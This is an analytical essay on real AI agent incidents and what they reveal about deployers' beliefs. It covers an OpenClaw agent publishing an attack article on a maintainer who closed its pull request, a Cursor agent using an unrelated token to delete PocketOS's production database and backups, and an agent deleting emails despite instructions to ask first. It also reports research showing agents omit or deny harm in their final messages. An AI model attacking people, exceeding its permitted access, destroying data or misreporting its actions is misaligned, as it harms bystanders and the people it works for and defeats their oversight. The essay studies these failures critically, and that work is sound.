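With a reader's help, Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity on GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared about eight hours into this 59-hour stretch, and the apology also appeared during it.

One person could hardly keep up that pace for 59 hours, so software must have done most of the work. The record is therefore good evidence against the theory that MJ Rathbun was a human pretending to be an AI.

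The GitHub record is much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was. The operator could have sent the agent a short private message at any point telling it to go after Shambaugh, and the record would have looked the same because such messages don't appear on GitHub. In the terms used earlier for the wording experiments, the Bayes factor between "the agent acted undirected" and "the operator directed it" is close to 1, so the record should barely change anyone's mind.

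Shambaugh recognizes this. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. By his estimates, the agent is 3.75 times as likely to have acted without direction as with it, a ratio that has to come from other evidence.

Some of that evidence has the same weakness as the activity record. Shambaugh notes that the posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, and that their style is typical of AI, while the operator's own writing wanders and has spelling mistakes. But the posts would look the same if the operator had asked the agent to write them. Shambaugh's better argument is that the agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble, but a troll might lose their nerve once the story spread.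 Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but added that prompting one to do it would be trivial. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable guess, though someone more suspicious of anonymous strangers could reasonably go lower.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, they called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs, then offer the fixes to the projects concerned.

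The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own data. The operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator was an amateur in that they had no safety specialists to consult, but they were clearly not a beginner with computers.

The operator supervised the agent very little. They told it to set its own reminders to check for mentions, find projects and reply to comments. They also told it to blog often so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator had a chance to step in, but usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

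Each OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its personality. MJ Rathbun's file described it as "a scientific programming God!" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to let anyone intimidate it. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game".

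Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave often need elaborate tricks to get around its safeguards, and this file contained none. It is still a poor set of instructions for an agent that offers code to strangers who may refuse it, because "don't stand down" comes close to telling the agent to fight every refusal.

The operator could not say when that line had entered the file. In a passage quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, they assumed that the file had changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is possible, since OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The agent is also supposed to tell its user about any changes, so if it added the line, either it didn't tell the operator or the operator paid no attention.

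The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported that people were angry about the article. The operator then left the agent running for six days and never explained why. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to stop it. The operator's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

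### The worst the operator could imagine

In the statement, the operator admitted that the experiment would take up maintainers' time and might waste their effort, but suggested that it could be worth it. According to commenters on Hacker News, the operator continued, "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account." A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

Shambaugh did close the PR, which the operator described as the worst outcome, and the attack followed. The operator's reasoning would have been sound if the agent could affect a project only by offering code, which maintainers can refuse. But the agent also had a website and instructions to use it, and matplotlib's volunteers could not take the site down.

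On Hacker News, Shambaugh wrote that the situation had "completely upended my life", although he didn't expect lasting damage. He was unusually well prepared, since he already knew how these agents worked, had removed his personal information from data brokers, and could spend hours that same day writing a reply. Even so, according to The Decoder, about a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side. Someone who first heard of the article from a prospective employer would have had a harder time.

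The operator wrote "at worst" after all this had happened. They may have been describing their earlier reasoning, in which case they had overlooked the website. Or they may have been defending the experiment in hindsight, in which case they apparently still didn't count the article as a serious harm.

### How far to trust the account

The operator has a reason to play down their part, and nobody can question them because they are anonymous. Some of what they admit is embarrassing, such as telling the agent not to ask them, and people seldom invent embarrassing details. But an operator who had ordered an attack on a stranger might admit to negligence in order to deny giving the order, since negligence is less shameful.

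The operator's statement is also unclear in one place. As Shambaugh reproduces it, the operator denies having told the agent to attack him and denies having read the article before it went up. Between these two denials is the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, this is an admission that the operator directed the agent, though the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

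The SOUL.md file that the operator shared matches one in a post on the agent's blog, apart from several missing lines at the end. The operator could also post to the blog, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The private messages from the first eight hours and dated copies of SOUL.md would be better evidence, but Shambaugh had neither. As the target, he is an interested party, but he published the activity data for others to check and set out the case against his own preferred explanation.

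### Capability, inclination and indifference

If the operator ordered the attack, there was no misjudgment to explain. If the agent acted without instructions to attack, the operator could have underestimated its abilities, misjudged its inclinations, or not cared enough about the people it might affect.

Little suggests that the operator underestimated the agent's capability. They had told it to search GitHub, write articles, publish them and answer people, and the attack required nothing else. They also kept it away from their own data and accounts, which suggests they thought it could do damage. They may never have imagined that it could combine these abilities against a particular person, but anyone who knows that an agent can write and publish posts about its work should realize that it can do the same about a critic.

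A mistake about the agent's inclinations fits better. The operator says they don't know why it responded to a rejection with a "takedown blog post", and they seem to have relied on one line telling it not to be an asshole to keep it civil, which is a form of overtrust. If someone had told them in January that the agent was able to write a hostile article about a programmer, they would probably have agreed and carried on, but if they had believed that it would write one in February, they might have asked to see its posts before it published them.

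Indifference is the best documented of the three, because the evidence for it is mostly the operator's actions. They protected their own data but did nothing comparable for the maintainers, whose time they were willing to waste. After the article came out, they knew what the agent could do and what it might do, so neither kind of misjudgment easily explains why they left it on for six more days. In their defense, the agent attacked nobody else, and they may have thought the instruction to be more professional had worked. But they had no assurance of that, and the risk fell on other people.

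The obvious missing precaution was a requirement that the agent get approval before publishing anything about a named person. The operator would then have seen the article before it was published, though they would still have had to care enough to read it.

### Whether dismissive talk played a part

Nothing in the operator's account suggests that they thought AI was weak or had heard anyone else say so. A summary by bb88, *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, quotes them as hoping that people would "finally have an agentic system that could actually be useful". The word "finally" may mean that earlier agents had disappointed them, but they were optimistic by the time they installed this one.

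People writing about OpenClaw also took it seriously. Six days before the article appeared, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (2026), in *Clankers with claws*, called the software "fascinating" and mentioned "repeated warnings" about giving it access to everything on one's machine. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things* called OpenClaw dangerous in its full title but described it as AI's "killer use case" for people without technical skills.

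Hansson kept his agent on a separate virtual machine to protect his personal data, as did MJ Rathbun's operator. If most of the warnings were about protecting the deployer's own data, a deployer could follow them carefully and still not consider the risk to strangers. Convenience matters too. In GitHub's *openclaw went viral meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Steinberger describes how hard it is to make the software both convenient and safe, and the article reports that users complained when the project tightened its restrictions. People who complain about restrictions may know well what the agent can do and want it to do more.

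Some onlookers dismissed the agent. Shambaugh mentions people who said OpenClaw agents were just computers playing characters, and replies that this is "true but irrelevant", since a burglar is a problem whether or not he is a career criminal. One reader told him that he overestimated the agent, because the article was a generic "callout" with some invented facts. The reader may well be right about the article's quality, but it still disrupted Shambaugh's life. A commenter on Hacker News insisted that AI can't inherently do anything dangerous. A deployer who believed that might be careless in the way the argument predicts, but these remarks came from bystanders after the attack, and nothing connects them to the person who ran MJ Rathbun.

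## PocketOS: a start-up's agent deletes its database

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, using his own name, unlike MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator. The hosting company and other programmers have since disputed parts of his account, but the basic facts are fairly clear, and so is much of what Crane had assumed about the agent.

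### Nine seconds

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane had it working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a login credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

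To do this, it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, which held the live data, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

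Railway's system deleted a volume's backups along with the volume, so PocketOS lost those too. The newest copy it could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS ran on the old copy until Railway recovered the data, which took two days. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports a 30-hour outage instead. That number probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time since the deletion. By then his customers were working again, though with large gaps in their records.

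### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for making data so easy to destroy. Railway accepted part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that anyone who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion command sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay for software. It had also been keeping separate disaster backups at another site.

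Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. *Empty Pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, describes an attempt to create a narrower token. Railway could limit a token to one environment, such as staging, but not to one kind of action, so a token that could change the live service's web addresses could also delete the live database. Railway was right that Crane's token had more access than necessary, but a narrower one might not have saved the data.

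The Daily WTF puts much of the blame on PocketOS, which left a key in its code, didn't read the instructions for its backups and relied on one company for both its data and its backups. The old copy suggests PocketOS had once kept backups elsewhere and stopped. These are fair criticisms, but the missing backup shows little about what Crane thought of AI, because a recent copy kept elsewhere would have protected him just as well against a tired employee's mistake as against an agent's.

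The article also suggests that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's requirement for human approval, but this is a guess. The requirement it describes applies to add-on tools that connect Cursor to services like Railway, and the agent sent its command directly rather than through those tools. Crane did not say which approval settings he was using.

Security companies mostly called the deletion a failure of access control. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security described it as a predictable result of how companies deploy agents. Keeper sells access controls, but *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by AI, comes to a similar conclusion. It identifies two layers of failure: the agent could reach a powerful token, and one command could destroy both the data and the backups.

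### The "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treated this as a confession. The Daily WTF objected that a language model can't explain its own reasoning, and that the agent had only produced plausible text from the rules and events in its context. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents can tell users what they want to hear.

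Some evidence suggests that agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported accidents offline and ran current models through them. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. PocketOS's agent admitted the harm, but its admission is no better as evidence of why it acted.

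The agent's admission is more useful as evidence of what the rules were. The rule the agent quoted most fully prohibited destructive "git" commands, which alter a project's saved code history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent correctly wrote that deleting the volume was far worse than anything the rule mentioned, but a rule written for git commands is a weak defense against other kinds of accidents. Crane says PocketOS's project also had its own explicit safety rules.

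### Two assumptions

Crane relied on two assumptions about the agent. The first was that written rules would restrain it. He stressed that he had used the best model on the market, with safety rules in its configuration, as the vendors recommend. This was overtrust, because the model usually followed the rules but nothing outside it enforced them.

The second assumption was that the agent could reach only what its task needed. Crane wrote that PocketOS "had no idea" the token could delete volumes, and would never have stored it had they known. In misjudging the token, he also misjudged the agent, because what an agent can do depends on the credentials it can find. Even a token limited to web addresses could have let the agent take PocketOS's customers offline. Leaving any credential within reach was safe only if the agent never looked for one or couldn't do much with it.

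So Crane trusted the agent too much and underestimated it at the same time. There is no contradiction, because the first belief was about what it would do and the second about what it could do. The two errors multiply:

chance of harm = chance that the agent tries something destructive × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose a deployer puts both chances at 1% over a year. She expects a disaster with a probability of one in 10,000. If the true figures are 5% and 100%, the probability is one in 20, or 500 times as high. Correcting only her trust in the rules would raise her estimate to one in 2,000, while correcting only her belief about what the agent can reach would raise it to one in 100. (All of these numbers are invented.)

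Crane's remark that he would never have stored the token somewhat supports the third link in the argument, that beliefs about capability affect precautions. But anyone might say that after losing a database, and he had already contacted lawyers.

The incident provides no evidence that dismissive talk was responsible. Crane called Opus 4.6 the most capable model in the industry and had chosen it partly for that reason. He would probably have agreed that it could find a key and write a command to delete a volume if someone asked it to. He underestimated how much it could access, a mistake people can make even when they think highly of a model's skill.

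Crane seems to have thought that a more capable model would be safer. He expected AI companies to say he should have used a better model, and answered that there wasn't one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, differences between the five models explained only 2% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the rebuilt accidents explained 75%. A more capable model may follow instructions better, but it is also better at getting around obstacles such as a credential that doesn't match.

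### Replit and the limits of written rules

The first assumption had already been publicly shown to be wrong nine months earlier. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a software business community, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt this accident in two versions. In one, the tests a programmer would run to check a repair used the live database and wiped part of it, while in the other they used a temporary database. Current models wiped live records in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second. In the first version, the ordinary way of finishing the job involved the live data, so the agents didn't have to look for a key as PocketOS's agent did.

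They also tested ways to prevent such harm, using accidents that each model had already repeated in at least two of three attempts. When the accident involved a rule, restating the rule in the user's message still left harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. A note after each tool's output, stating the hazard and its consequence, reduced harm to one in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models, compared with 83% to 98% when the note didn't mention the hazard.

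But a deployer can write such a warning only if she knows about the hazard. If Crane had known that the token would delete live data, he would have removed it instead of warning his agent about it.

Other research shows why people trust written rules. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorized to do. It went beyond the task in 17.1% of cases without the statement and in none with it. Wang and colleagues had selected accidents that models kept repeating, so their rules were bound to look weaker. Rules probably prevent many accidents, and a deployer who watches her agent obey them for months has good reason to think they work. She may then stop using the protections that would still work when a rule fails.

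Looking for credentials isn't unusual for coding agents either. In one test in *SNARE* (2026), researchers asked four agents only to move an old database to a new format, and all four exposed live credentials. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, about one in five harmless tasks led to an unauthorized action, though the researchers had designed the tasks to provoke such actions.

Requiring a person's approval is a more dependable protection. When Wang and colleagues made agents ask a simulated user before acting, none of the five models caused harm. But one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, finished only seven of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any protection. A small company that bought an agent to save time has a reason to turn off approvals, whatever it thinks the agent can do.

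### The argument that hype is the greater danger

Critics of AI hype instead blame accidents like this on exaggerated claims, which they argue lead people to hand too much over to AI systems. If so, hype would be more dangerous to deployers than dismissing AI. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna hold this view, as do Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Gary Marcus, who had praised Apple's puzzle study, made the same argument about PocketOS in *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*.

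Marcus criticizes "vibe coding", which means asking an AI for software in ordinary language and barely checking the code it writes. He says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed that AI could replace the people who design and maintain software as well as those who write it, and he objects to that claim. He thinks such claims have produced a generation of amateurs who don't know that they need separate backups, close supervision and someone who understands the systems. Skilled programmers can get astonishing results from the same tools because they check the output carefully.

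Marcus argues that Crane believed the AI companies' built-in instructions and guardrails would protect him, and found out that they were only advisory. He writes that blaming users is "half right". Users do make mistakes, such as working without proper backups or monitoring, but he takes these as proof that companies still need software engineers.

Parts of Crane's account fit the argument about hype. He wrote that his setup was what the vendors tell developers to use, and quoted Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails". Railway had promoted its new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. Even in Railway's response to the accident, Abdelwahab assured customers that, with this connection's fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can't be right if any of the tools can change a customer's systems, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool.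 A deployer who believed Abdelwahab's assurance would probably supervise her agent less.

Other parts fit less well. Crane ran a software company, and some of its customers had been with it for five years, so he was not an amateur drawn in by a speech. He could also have heard warnings. Cursor's own chief executive had warned about vibe coding four months earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*). In January, *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay by someone who works at an AI company, described results far short of what enthusiasts had promised. The Daily WTF says the dangers were well known, and compares people who ignore them to motorcyclists who ride without a helmet because they think they won't get hurt. We can't tell from Crane's post alone whether he had been misled or had taken a chance.

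There is better evidence that people expect too much of AI in everyday use. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In one, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did them:

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
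|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed well but overestimated the chatbot's. On the easier tasks, they took ten seconds longer with AI than without it. Experience didn't correct the error in another experiment, where people who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone, and were more likely to believe it saved time. In the eight-week laboratory trial, however, people who used models came to think less of them.

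This supports the claim that people hand work to AI too readily, but Yu and colleagues measured time and effort, not danger. Someone can overestimate the time an agent will save and still underestimate the damage it could do. The experiments also didn't test whether hype was the cause.

Hype could still be more dangerous than dismissive talk, because the number of accidents depends on both how many people deploy agents and how risky each deployment is. Exaggerated claims should increase the number of deployments and, by encouraging overtrust, perhaps the risk of each one. Dismissive talk should reduce the number of deployments, because people who think AI is useless mostly don't install it. To cause more accidents overall, it would have to make the remaining deployments much riskier. Nobody has measured either effect.

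Dismissive language about AI can come with warnings rather than reassurance. Marcus wrote that Cursor's failure was unsurprising in a system that copies data without understanding it. The Daily WTF called a language model a statistical machine for producing plausible text, and Railway's post called the agent a "next word predictor machine". All three urged more precautions, and two told readers outright not to trust coding agents. They wrote after an accident, for readers who mostly knew something about software. A shop owner who hears "it's just autocomplete" on the radio may take it differently. But such language can give people a reason for caution, as it seemed to for viewers of the machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

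### Deployers who knew the risks

People who study AI's abilities should have fewer of these accidents if disbelief in those abilities is the main cause. Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Summer Yue lost control of an OpenClaw agent she was using to manage her email. Fortune (2026) described her as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research".

Yue had told the agent to confirm with her before acting, but it deleted her emails anyway. In a post that Willison reproduced, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she lost hundreds of messages.

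Her trust in the agent was not reckless. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Wang and colleagues explain that on her real inbox, the agent compacted its context, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version to make room, and lost her instruction in the process. A small test inbox might never have triggered this, however many times she repeated the trial.

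Her mistake resembles Crane's first assumption much more than his second. She knew the agent could delete email, so she told it to ask first. She wrongly assumed that a written instruction would last for the whole task.

In 2026, Anthropic's models also reached real companies' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Neither Yue nor Anthropic was skeptical of AI's capabilities, and both knew far more about AI than PocketOS did. Correcting small deployers' beliefs about what AI can do would therefore not be enough to keep them safe, especially if they kept relying on written instructions or a setup nobody had checked.

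The four cases without a skeptic (MJ Rathbun, PocketOS, Yue and Anthropic) are weak evidence about whether skepticism raises a deployer's risk. If few deployers are skeptics, few accidents will involve one, even if skeptics are unusually careless. Suppose that 5% of deployers are skeptics and that they have accidents at twice the rate of the others. They would account for about 9.5% of accidents, and four accidents picked at random would have roughly a two-in-three chance of including none of theirs. Even so, on these invented figures, making skeptics as careful as everyone else would prevent only about 5% of accidents.
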